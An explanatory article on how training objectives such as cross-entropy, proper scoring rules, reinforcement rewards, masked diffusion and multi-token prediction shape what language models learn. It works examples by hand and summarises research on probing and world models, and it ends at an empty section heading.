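# How the Training Objective Shapes What a Language Model Learns

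## What is a training objective, and how does it change a model?

A training objective is a quantity, averaged over the training data, that a learning procedure lowers or raises. Engineers call it a loss when the procedure lowers it and a reward when the procedure raises it. Developers of a large language model choose an objective and a collection of data rather than writing the model's behaviour by hand. An automatic procedure then makes an enormous number of small changes to the numbers inside the model, in whatever direction lowers the loss or raises the reward. The same process produces the model's spelling, arithmetic, tone and bad habits. It is therefore useful in practice to know what one can predict about a trained model from its objective and data.

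### Tokens, scores and probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average number of tokens per word depends on the language. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers, whereas most English words in their examples are one token each.

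A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Technically, the model is only this function from contexts to probabilities. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the function again.

The neural network inside the model does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a raw score for each token, known as a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

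pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. For example, if the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut to four words, as in the textbook, scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four scores would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter.

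### One training step, worked by hand

The usual loss for a language model is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction it is

loss = −Σᵢ yᵢ ln pᵢ

where the target y is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other. The zeros wipe out all terms but one, so the loss comes down to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. If the text went on with "all", the prediction above costs about 0.8. If it went on with "that", the same prediction costs about 2.5. Full confidence in the right token costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability of the right token approaches zero. Over a longer passage, training uses the average of these costs.

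To lower the loss, the procedure needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in each score. The list of those slopes is the gradient. Softmax and the logarithm partly cancel each other here: the loss equals minus the score of the correct token plus ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and its slope with respect to each score is just

pᵢ − yᵢ

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) gives a short derivation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the result as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what happened.

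Now suppose that there are only three tokens, that all three scores are 0, and that the first token is the correct one. Each token has a probability of 1/3, and the loss is ln 3, or 1.10. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the scores, multiplied by a step size (the learning rate). With a step size of 1:

| | Correct token | Each wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.33 | 0.33 |
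| Gradient | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Score after | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Probability after | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The loss falls from 1.10 to 0.55. A second step raises the correct token's probability to 0.72 and cuts the loss to 0.33. This drop is smaller because the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target, which drives the update, has narrowed. The two wrong tokens lose equal amounts of probability. Even if one were a good synonym for the correct token, its target would still be 0, and the update would lower its probability as much as that of a nonsense word.

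A real model computes its scores from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so training can change the scores only by changing the weights. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the gap. The chapter *Logistic Regression* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives a small example. A program classifies film reviews as positive or negative from two counts, the number of positive words and the number of negative words. All its weights start at 0, so it gives any review a 50% chance of being positive. It is then trained on one positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. The slope for each weight is the prediction error, −0.5, times the matching count. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on positive words rises to 0.15, the weight on negative words rises to 0.10, and a constant term rises to 0.05. The program now gives this review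 a 67% chance of being positive.

The second of those changes teaches the program something false about language. Negative words now count towards a positive verdict because two of them appeared in a review labelled positive. Gradient descent adjusts every weight that can lower the loss on the example, and only training on other reviews with different labels can bring that weight back down. Because the program uses the same weights for all inputs, one example also shifts its verdict on reviews it has never seen. Both effects also occur in large language models, where one update changes billions of shared weights.

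With suitable step sizes, gradient descent moves the small film-review classifier toward the lowest possible loss from any starting point. Training a large network with many layers has no such guarantee and may settle on a worse solution, which matters when predicting the result.

### What the designer chooses

A language model's training objective specifies what the model sees, what target or score it gets, and how errors are penalized. Designers can vary each of these independently.

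In next-token prediction, the model predicts each token using only the tokens before it, while in masked prediction it uses the visible tokens on both sides of a gap. The earlier tokens in next-token training can be either the true ones or ones the model produced itself. Standard training uses the true ones, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the true text is "So long and thanks", but after "So long and" the model gives most of its probability to "farewell". Training penalizes the model for giving "thanks" a low probability, then moves on to the next position with "So long and thanks" as the context, discarding "farewell".

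Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950. A player guesses a text piece by piece, hears the right answer after each miss, and always continues from the correct text so far. Under teacher forcing, a model likewise learns to predict each token of a passage from the correct text before it, even if its earlier guesses were wrong. When the model writes, however, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any uncorrected mistakes.

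The target can come from the text itself, a person or a program. Ordinary text already contains the next token, so it needs no human labels; researchers call this self-supervised learning. A person can supply a target by writing a good answer or picking the better of two. A program can check an answer and return a score. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples asks for an essay on aluminium cans in food storage, with the words "waste", "material" and "meal" and more than 30 sentences. A program can verify the keywords and the length, but these checks don't measure the essay's quality, so a dull or false essay that meets the constraints gets full marks.

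The way an objective penalizes errors can completely change what a model learns, even when the contexts and targets stay the same. Suppose that a certain context is followed by token A 70% of the time and by token B 30% of the time. Under a logarithmic penalty, the model does best on average by giving A a probability of 0.7. A penalty that rewards true probabilities in this way is called a proper scoring rule. Now suppose the penalty is instead one minus the probability given to the token that occurred, which seems just as sensible. Giving A a probability of 0.7 then produces an average penalty of 0.42, while giving it a probability of 1 produces only 0.30, so the model does best by always predicting A.

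### Entropy and KL divergence

Shannon's game also shows that part of the loss arises because the text is unpredictable. In the sample game that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the player needs the most help at the beginnings of words and wherever many continuations would fit, and even a perfect player would make wrong guesses there.

Entropy measures this unavoidable part. If r(x) is the true probability of outcome x, the entropy is

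H(r) = −Σ r(x) ln r(x)

which is the average cross-entropy loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. For a fair coin it is 0.69. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten it is 0.33, and for a coin with two heads it is 0.

KL divergence measures the rest, the extra loss that comes from using the wrong probabilities. For true probabilities r and a model's probabilities p it is

D(r ‖ p) = Σ r(x) ln [r(x) / p(x)]

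KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.51. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten and the model gives heads 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. KL divergence therefore depends on which distribution supplies the outcomes, unlike an ordinary distance, which is the same in both directions.

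The average cross-entropy loss is the sum of the data's entropy and the divergence between the data and the model's probabilities. For a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20 per toss, of which 0.69 is entropy and 0.51 is divergence. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) states the same identity for whole sequences of text. Neither term depends on whether the data are true. The entropy also does not depend on the model, so training can reduce only the divergence, as far as the model's capacity allows.

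### The stages of training

Developers train a modern language model in stages, changing the objective along the way. Jurafsky and Martin count four stages because they separate rewards based on human preferences from rewards based on checkable answers, but there are three if we group the stages by the kind of objective.

| Stage | What the model sees | Target or score | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
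| Pretraining | The true earlier tokens of a text | The next token | Lowers cross-entropy |
| Supervised fine-tuning | An instruction and the true earlier tokens of an example answer | The next token of the answer | Lowers cross-entropy on the answer |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt and the model's own earlier tokens | A score for the answer | Raises the average score |

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, the model wrote that the small dog crossed the road, which is quite a plausible continuation of the English words.

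Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers collect instructions with good answers, and the model learns to predict the answers token by token. In an example from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), the instruction asks for the square of 2 and the answer is "The result is 4". The loss covers only the answer, and the instruction serves as context. These datasets are small compared with pretraining data, with tens or hundreds of thousands of samples and sometimes fewer. Xiao and Zhu attribute the large effect of so little data to pretraining, citing the common view that the model already has the knowledge it needs and fine-tuning activates it.

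In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from a target token. Each answer gets a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In the three-token example, suppose the correct token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Starting from 1/3 each, one step of size 1 on the expected reward raises the correct token's probability to 0.41 on average, compared with 0.58 under cross-entropy. The difference is much larger when the correct token is unlikely, because a reward can reinforce only answers the model produces. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001, the slope with respect to that token's score is nearly 1 in size for cross-entropy and about 0.001 for expected reward.

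When the score comes from people, it is usually based on comparisons in which a person, or another model, picks the better of two answers. The preferred answer may still not be good. In one preference dataset, the preferred answer to whether ketchup counts as a smoothie claims that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the US. Jurafsky and Martin note that many preferred answers in such datasets are poor, but that training on them seems to help anyway as long as the rejected answers are worse. When the score comes from a verifier (a program or model that marks answers right or wrong, as in mathematics), people do not need to judge each answer.

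The training stages produce measurable differences between models. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen openly available models on four sets of reasoning problems, and asked whether a model that grows more certain of its answer while it reasons also moves towards the correct one. In base models, growing certainty did not reliably accompany movement towards the correct answer. The link was generally stronger in models that had supervised or reasoning-oriented training after pretraining, and in a controlled fine-tuning experiment it emerged during supervised training itself. This fits the objectives, because fine-tuning on correct worked solutions explicitly ties a chain of reasoning to a correct answer, while predicting general text does not. The link could still weaken when the problems were too hard for the model.

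## What does predicting the next token teach a model?

Training on next-token prediction pushes a model towards the conditional probabilities of its training text. Recall that the average cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model, and that training can lower only the divergence. A short piece of algebra shows which model makes it smallest. Take a single context, and let r(x) be the frequency with which token x follows it in the text and p(x) the probability that the model gives to x. The divergence cannot fall below zero, because ln u is never greater than u − 1. Setting u = p(x) / r(x), and summing over the tokens that do sometimes follow the context, gives

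Σ r(x) ln [p(x) / r(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) − Σ r(x) ≤ 0

and the left-hand side is the divergence with its sign reversed. The divergence is zero only if p(x) = r(x) for every token. The minimiser of the loss, meaning the model that would score best with unlimited data and capacity, is therefore the true conditional distribution of the text.

The probability of a document is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model with perfect next-token probabilities would give every document its correct probability. For the same reason, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) can treat lowering the next-token loss as equivalent to making whole documents more probable. Masked prediction uses the same loss with different contexts, so a different set of conditional probabilities minimises it.

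### Scoring rules that reward true probabilities

In the earlier example, the context continues with token A 70% of the time and token B 30% of the time. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, all of which is entropy. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is a little lower whenever A occurs but rises to 4.6 whenever B occurs. The table compares this logarithmic loss with two other ways of scoring the same forecasts. The first is the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. The second, the Brier score, is twice that probability minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

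| Probability given to A | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average probability of the outcome (higher is better) | Average Brier score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.580 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.660 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.696 | 0.41 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.700 | 0.40 |

The log loss and the Brier score are both best, on average, when the forecast is 0.7, while the plain probability of the outcome is best when the forecast is 1, as in the earlier example. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reject plain probability as a measure of language models because it favours a model that understates how uncertain the text is.

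A scoring rule is proper if the true probabilities score at least as well on average as any other forecast, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) uses a further property, locality, to explain why nearly all language models train on the logarithmic score. A rule is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic score is the only rule that is both proper and local, apart from changes of scale and added constants. The Brier score, by contrast, needs the probabilities of all possible outcomes, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

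Strictly proper rules also favour calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. A next-token predictor's claims have the form "this token comes next", and the minimiser of cross-entropy is calibrated about them. But a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between contexts. If half the contexts in a body of text always continue with A and the other half always with B, a model that gives both tokens 0.5 everywhere is perfectly calibrated but has a loss of 0.69, while a model that can tell the contexts apart has a loss of 0. Cross-entropy therefore rewards distinguishing between contexts as well as calibration.

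The choice of scoring rule matters in practice, even though all strictly proper rules have the same minimiser in theory. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarization models from scratch with the logarithm, the Brier score and the spherical score (the probability of the outcome divided by the length of the whole probability vector), applying each rule one token at a time to keep the sums manageable. Models trained with the logarithm learned fastest and ended with the best results on all three datasets, while those trained with the Brier score came last. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because the logarithm has larger gradients early in training and because the other training settings came from earlier work that had used the logarithm.

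When the correct token has a probability of 0.001, the log loss has a slope of nearly 1, while the Brier score has a slope between 0.002 and 0.004. A new model gives nearly every correct token a tiny probability, so under the Brier score it gets hardly any signal early in training.

The order reversed when Shao and colleagues used the other rules only for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model trained with the logarithm, on 52,000 instructions. Using the Brier or the spherical score instead of the logarithm for fine-tuning raised translation quality by more than 3 points on average on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The gain for the larger LLaMA-13B was about 1.5 points. On a set of small translation datasets, however, the switch slightly lowered the average for models whose earlier training had deliberately softened the targets. Adding similar softening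 to the new rules removed this drop.

In a separate translation experiment, the log loss got markedly worse during such fine-tuning while the translations improved, possibly because the program searches for a highly probable translation. Quality would then depend mostly on the top few candidates, whereas the log loss depends heavily on tokens the model gave very little probability. Whatever the reason, two objectives with the same minimiser can push a real model in different directions, because a real model never reaches the minimiser.

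*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* is a case where the logarithm is unavailable. The model predicts a vector of continuous numbers that stands for a chunk of several tokens, and it can produce samples but cannot compute their probabilities. Shao and colleagues trained it with the energy score, which is strictly proper and needs only samples:

score = E‖x′ − x″‖ − 2 E‖x − y‖

Here x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from the model, y is the true vector, and E denotes an average. The first term rewards samples that differ from each other, and the second rewards samples close to y. Without the first term, the model would do best by always producing the same central guess. With four tokens per vector, a model of 371 million parameters came close to an ordinary transformer of 281 million (5.72 against 6.05 on a scale built from Brier scores) with 44% less training computation. With one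 token per vector, the method did worse than ordinary training and used more computation. Next-token cross-entropy is thus one of several workable ways to match the distribution of text, and in these experiments it worked better for single tokens.

### What people write and what is true

In the derivation, r(x) is a frequency in text. If 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a popular myth and 30% give the correct answer, the model that minimises the loss gives the myth a probability of 0.7. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 3.23 instead of 0.61, so training would raise the myth's probability towards 0.7.

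How often a myth appears in training text depends on the context. A medical myth may be common on forums and rare in textbooks, and a model lowers its loss by learning this difference. It then continues a forum post with the myth and a textbook passage with the correct answer. A false answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the correct one, since it may have continued the question as if it came from a kind of document where the myth is common.

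TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, targets this gap between text and truth with questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The largest models of the time were generally less truthful on it than smaller ones. This fits the objective, because a model that predicts human text better also predicts human errors better. Current assistants are also trained on instructions and rewards, so their answers no longer show the effect of prediction alone. Imitation also doesn't explain every falsehood. Models make some false statements that nobody ever wrote, partly because of how training and tests score guesses.

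### Tracking the source behind the text

Matching the frequencies of text can still require a model to know a lot about whatever produced the text. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text beginning "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can easily produce such a text by choosing the primes first, multiplying them and putting the product at the front. A model that predicts the text from left to right has to factor the product, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large enough numbers.

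Much less extreme cases have the same structure. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies sources that have hidden states and, at each step, emit a token and move to another state with fixed probabilities. Its simplest example repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, so it has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle.

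A predictor that knows these rules still has to work out where in the cycle the source is. Its belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. In symbols, if the row vector η holds these probabilities and the matrix T(x) holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state, the belief after seeing x is

η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

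Suppose a predictor starts with no information about the source's position. After "01", the random digit must come next, because the source would have followed a random 0 with another 0. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. But if that digit is 1, the predictions for the following digit differ. After "011" it is certainly 0, while after "101" it is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

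A predictor that remembered only its next-token probabilities would treat "01" and "10" alike and predict less accurately one step later. Training a model to predict only the next token can therefore teach it about the more distant future. This argument holds strictly for recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. It is looser for transformers, the networks behind most current language models, because a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens and could work out the position again each time. Experiments are needed to show whether trained transformers keep such distinctions.

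Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of known sources and looked for the belief states in the activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to a prediction. One source had three hidden states and three tokens, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations at the end of the network to the three probabilities in each belief state reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fit was not an artefact of having many activations.

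Their second source emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states have identical next-token probabilities, which makes it easier to test whether the network represents the belief states or only those probabilities. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances inside the network, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The network therefore kept information that it did not need for its next prediction. The researchers found this information only by combining the activations of all layers. The final layer, where the network only needs to predict the next token, had lost it.

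These sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the full set of belief states would not fit into a network's activations, so a large model could hold at best a compressed version. The experiments show where the information is, but not how the network updates or uses it.

### A board inside a move predictor

Othello has a larger hidden state. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A transcript lists the squares played but not the colours of the discs, even though the colours determine which moves are legal.

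Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello from game transcripts alone. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the model could not learn strategy from them. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether the model had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with all four openings, this copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

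They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict something about the input from a network's activations, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes never got below 20% error. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe does work on the same trained network if it labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, instead of by colour. A probe's success can therefore depend on the choice of labels.

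A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its computation. The predicted moves changed to match the altered board, which is much stronger evidence than the probe alone. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) goes further, treating Othello training as support for the idea that language models can learn the rules of a complex system instead of merely memorizing patterns. That is a fair reading for legal moves in Othello, but the game is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact, the transcript completely determines the board, and a model cannot avoid illegal moves for long without something equivalent to the board.

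### A theorem about longer stretches of text

Cao and Vempala prove that training a recurrent network on next-token loss alone can also make its longer continuations hard to distinguish from real text. They define a distinguisher as a program that takes the beginning of a document and the k tokens that follow, and outputs yes or no. It might check a bracket rule or a line of arithmetic. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and how often for the real ones. For any k, any limits on the distinguisher's size and running time, and any tolerance ε, this training can produce a network against which no distinguisher within those limits has an advantage greater than ε.

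The proof uses each distinguisher to improve the model. If a distinguisher has advantage α, one can build a new model by multiplying the probabilities of the continuations it flags by a factor smaller than 1 and rescaling. This lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/4k per token, and the new network is only moderately larger than the old one. If the best network of the next size up improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, then no distinguisher can have an advantage above ε against the best network of the current size, because using it would have produced a bigger improvement. With a window of k = 10 tokens and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, this threshold is 0.00025 per token. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so it can drop by more than the threshold only a limited number of times. A size chosen at random from a wide enough range therefore works with a probability of at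 least 0.9, even if the distinguishers are unknown.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It requires the best network of each size, which gradient descent may not find. It also measures loss on the true distribution of documents, so it doesn't establish how many training documents a model would need. The network's size grows only polynomially with k, but its running time can grow exponentially. Cao and Vempala think exponential running time is unavoidable for some texts, because a small program can check a factorization that no fast program is likely to find.

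The guarantee also covers only continuations of real documents, and it is that they will resemble the training text. Suppose a small network can check the derivations in that text. If they are all correct, the model's derivations will nearly always be correct within the window, and if a tenth of them contain mistakes, so will about a tenth of the model's. Outside the training distribution, even perfect prediction may help little. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) proves that an opponent can choose moves that defeat a player who always makes the best reply to a predictor's forecasts.

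### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from geometric patterns, which Isaac Newton later explained with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict the next token also gets from predicting positions to learning the law behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the planets' positions into tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on them. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

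They then fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They fine-tuned it further on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one formula was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple learner given the true masses, positions and velocities.

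Missing information about mass explains little of the model's failure to recover the law. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so predicting the path gives a model no reason to estimate the mass. But in the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit so that they depended only on distance and direction. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and showed it a few of the answers for every system in the test. The resulting formula was still nonsensical.

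The force test is an example of a more general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune copies of a model on many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the hidden state, then examine how each copy answers new inputs. A model that generalizes by the hidden state should treat two inputs alike if they share a state and often treat them differently if they don't.

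On Othello the models did poorly by this standard, although their top predictions were legal at least about 90% of the time. They tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the reconstructed board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one, which is all the model needs to predict a legal next move.

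This is compatible with the finding that a probe can read nearly the whole board, because the methods measure different things. A probe trained on many examples tests whether the information is somewhere in the activations. The intervention by Li and colleagues tests whether the network uses it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues test which information a network relies on when it learns something new from a hundred examples. A network can contain the full board and use it to predict moves, yet rely on other information when it learns a new task, because the next-token loss rewards only the predictions. The architecture and the course of training determine how the network organizes whatever the loss doesn't constrain.

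The inductive bias probe can test only for a hidden state that the researcher proposes, so a low score does not rule out some other orderly account of the domain. Its Othello version also covered only a narrow part of the game, using 210 ten-move openings that were all rearrangements of the same moves. The result still matters in practice, because models that scored better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned on new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs.

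### Traces of probable text

Large language models are harder to test in this way, because nobody can write down the hidden state behind ordinary text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) instead uses the training task, the training distribution and the architecture to describe the problem a language model has to solve, and derives from this where a model should succeed and fail. It mainly predicts that accuracy will depend on how probable the task and the answer are as text, even where probability should be irrelevant.

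Predicting the next token teaches a model to take account of how common words are, which can cause mistakes in tasks such as decoding a cipher. In rot-13, each letter stands for the letter thirteen places further along the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one solution. If a model's decoding is slightly unreliable, the letters alone might give an unusual word a probability of 80% and a similar common word 20%. If the common word is twenty times as frequent in text, combining the two sources of evidence lowers the unusual word's probability to only 17%. This weighting lowers the loss on ordinary text, where the common word is usually right, but it produces a fluent mistake when the message contains the unusual word.

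The paper reports such failures on rot-13 and on forming acronyms, but adds that it is remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word can do these tasks at all. Tests of this kind show that the training text influences a model's behaviour, but they cannot identify the computation behind it. Their results also depend on how reliable the model is, since a model that decoded every letter with certainty would not need word frequencies. In 2024 the same researchers repeated their tests on o1, an OpenAI model with additional training in reasoning. It did much better than its predecessors on many of the tasks, but it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the correct answer was a probable piece of text.

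## Does it matter which tokens are hidden and which are shown?

Next-token prediction hides everything to the right of the current position. A designer can hide other parts of a text instead and keep the same cross-entropy loss. The choice affects which conditional probabilities a model learns, how fast it learns them and, in one well-studied case, which facts it can recall. The table shows the model's input and prediction targets under five objectives for the training sentence "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo". For simplicity, each word is one token.

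| Objective | What the model sees | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The zookeeper fed the | panda |
| Masked prediction | The zookeeper fed the (gap) bamboo | panda |
| Span corruption | The zookeeper (gap 1) panda (gap 2) | (gap 1) fed the (gap 2) bamboo |
| Masked diffusion | (gap) zookeeper (gap) the (gap) (gap) | The, fed, panda, bamboo |
| Multi-token prediction | The zookeeper fed the | panda, bamboo |

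Masked prediction, which Google's BERT model popularised in 2018, hides a fixed share of the tokens, often 15%. Span corruption replaces each missing run of tokens with a single marker, and the model generates the missing runs from left to right. Masked diffusion draws a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each text, so the model trains on texts that range from nearly complete to entirely masked. To generate text, it starts with every token masked and fills them in over several rounds. Multi-token prediction uses the same context as next-token prediction but predicts several upcoming tokens instead of one.

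### One formula, different contexts

All five objectives average the same quantity,

−ln p(xᵢ | z)

where z is the visible context and xᵢ is the hidden token at position i. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, write next-token prediction and masked diffusion in this form, and point out that they differ only in how training picks the context and the position. The network differs too. A next-token model needs a causal mask, which stops each position from using later tokens, because otherwise the network could copy the answer from its input. In return, one pass over a text trains the model at every position, while masked prediction trains it only at the gaps.

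A tiny corpus illustrates how the choice of context affects the loss. Suppose the training text consists of two equally common sentences, "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo" and "The zookeeper fed the lion meat". Predicting from left to right, the best possible model has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the animal and zero on the food, because the animal determines the food. Predicting from right to left, it has a loss of 0.69 on the food and zero on the animal. The total loss equals the entropy of the sentence in either order.

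Masked diffusion has the same minimum. At masking rate t, both informative words are hidden with probability t², which costs 2 ln 2. If either word is visible, it gives away the other and the cost is zero. The objective divides the loss at each rate by t and averages over all rates:

∫₀¹ (1/t) · t² · 2 ln 2 dt = ln 2

Hong and colleagues prove the general result that, with unlimited capacity, the lowest possible loss for both objectives is the entropy of the data. But when masked prediction hides only one word at a time, a model can restore "panda" next to "bamboo", or "bamboo" next to "panda", without any loss. It could therefore reach a loss of zero without learning how often zookeepers feed pandas rather than lions. It would learn how the words of a text constrain each other but not how probable the text is.

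Two objectives with the same minimum can take very different amounts of training to approach it. According to earlier work that Hong and colleagues cite, masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much computation as next-token prediction to reach the same validation loss (the loss on text held out of training). One possible reason is that a diffusion model has to learn to fill gaps in every possible order. Another is that words depend mostly on their neighbours, which random masking often hides.

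To separate the effect of the number of orders from that of missing neighbours, Hong and colleagues trained three models with causal attention for a million steps each. One predicted tokens from left to right, one in a fixed shuffled order, and one in a new random order each time. The two shuffled models performed equally well, although one had only a single order to learn, and the left-to-right model did far better than both. The number of orders therefore seems to matter much less than the missing neighbours.

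Random masking wastes computation when nearly all or nearly none of the tokens are hidden. When every token is hidden, a model can do no better than predict overall word frequencies. The diffusion model had reached that limit, a loss of 7.02, by step 10,000, but training kept including nearly blank texts for the remaining 990,000 steps. When almost everything is visible, most of the visible tokens are too far from the gap to affect the update much. Hong and colleagues checked this by hiding eight more tokens around a gap and comparing the gradients before and after. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, was 0.11 when the eight tokens lay within 4 positions of the gap and 0.94 when they lay within 128. Drawing intermediate masking rates more often let the model reach the same validation loss up to about four times faster. This changed how often each context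 appeared in training but not the best prediction in each context.

### Several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction predicts later tokens without seeing the ones just before them, and more data cannot fix the errors this causes. In the zookeeper corpus, the best prediction after "The zookeeper fed the" gives "panda" and "lion" equal probability as the next token, and "bamboo" and "meat" equal probability as the one after. Because the model predicts the food without seeing the animal, its lowest possible loss is 1.39 instead of 0.69. If a program then draws both words independently, half of its sentences give meat to the panda or bamboo to the lion. Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* to argue that the ordinary loss is unsuited to writing several tokens at once. Masked diffusion has the same problem whenever it fills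 several gaps in one round, because it also draws them independently.

Many developers avoid the problem by treating the extra tokens as a draft that an ordinary next-token model then checks. Others use multi-token prediction as an auxiliary objective alongside the next-token loss, partly because they hope it will improve planning on puzzles such as the path-star task, where teacher forcing causes trouble.

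Kirchenbauer and colleagues change the target instead. They use two copies of a trained next-token model, a student and a teacher. The student receives a prefix followed by placeholders and predicts several tokens in one pass. The teacher then predicts which token should follow at each point, given the student's earlier tokens, and its predictions become the targets. If the student predicts "lion bamboo", the teacher's target after "lion" is "meat", and training moves the student towards it. The resulting models generated text more than three times as fast, and their accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by less than 5%. Results were worse when the targets were the real next tokens of the training text, even if the teacher had generated that text.

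The method is faster, but its objective in the main experiments no longer teaches the student the frequencies of the text. The target was the teacher's single most probable token, so a student that minimized this loss would always write the same continuation. For example, it would write that the panda was fed bamboo every time and never mention the lion. This matters little for a mathematics problem with one answer.

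### Next-token and masked training for encoders

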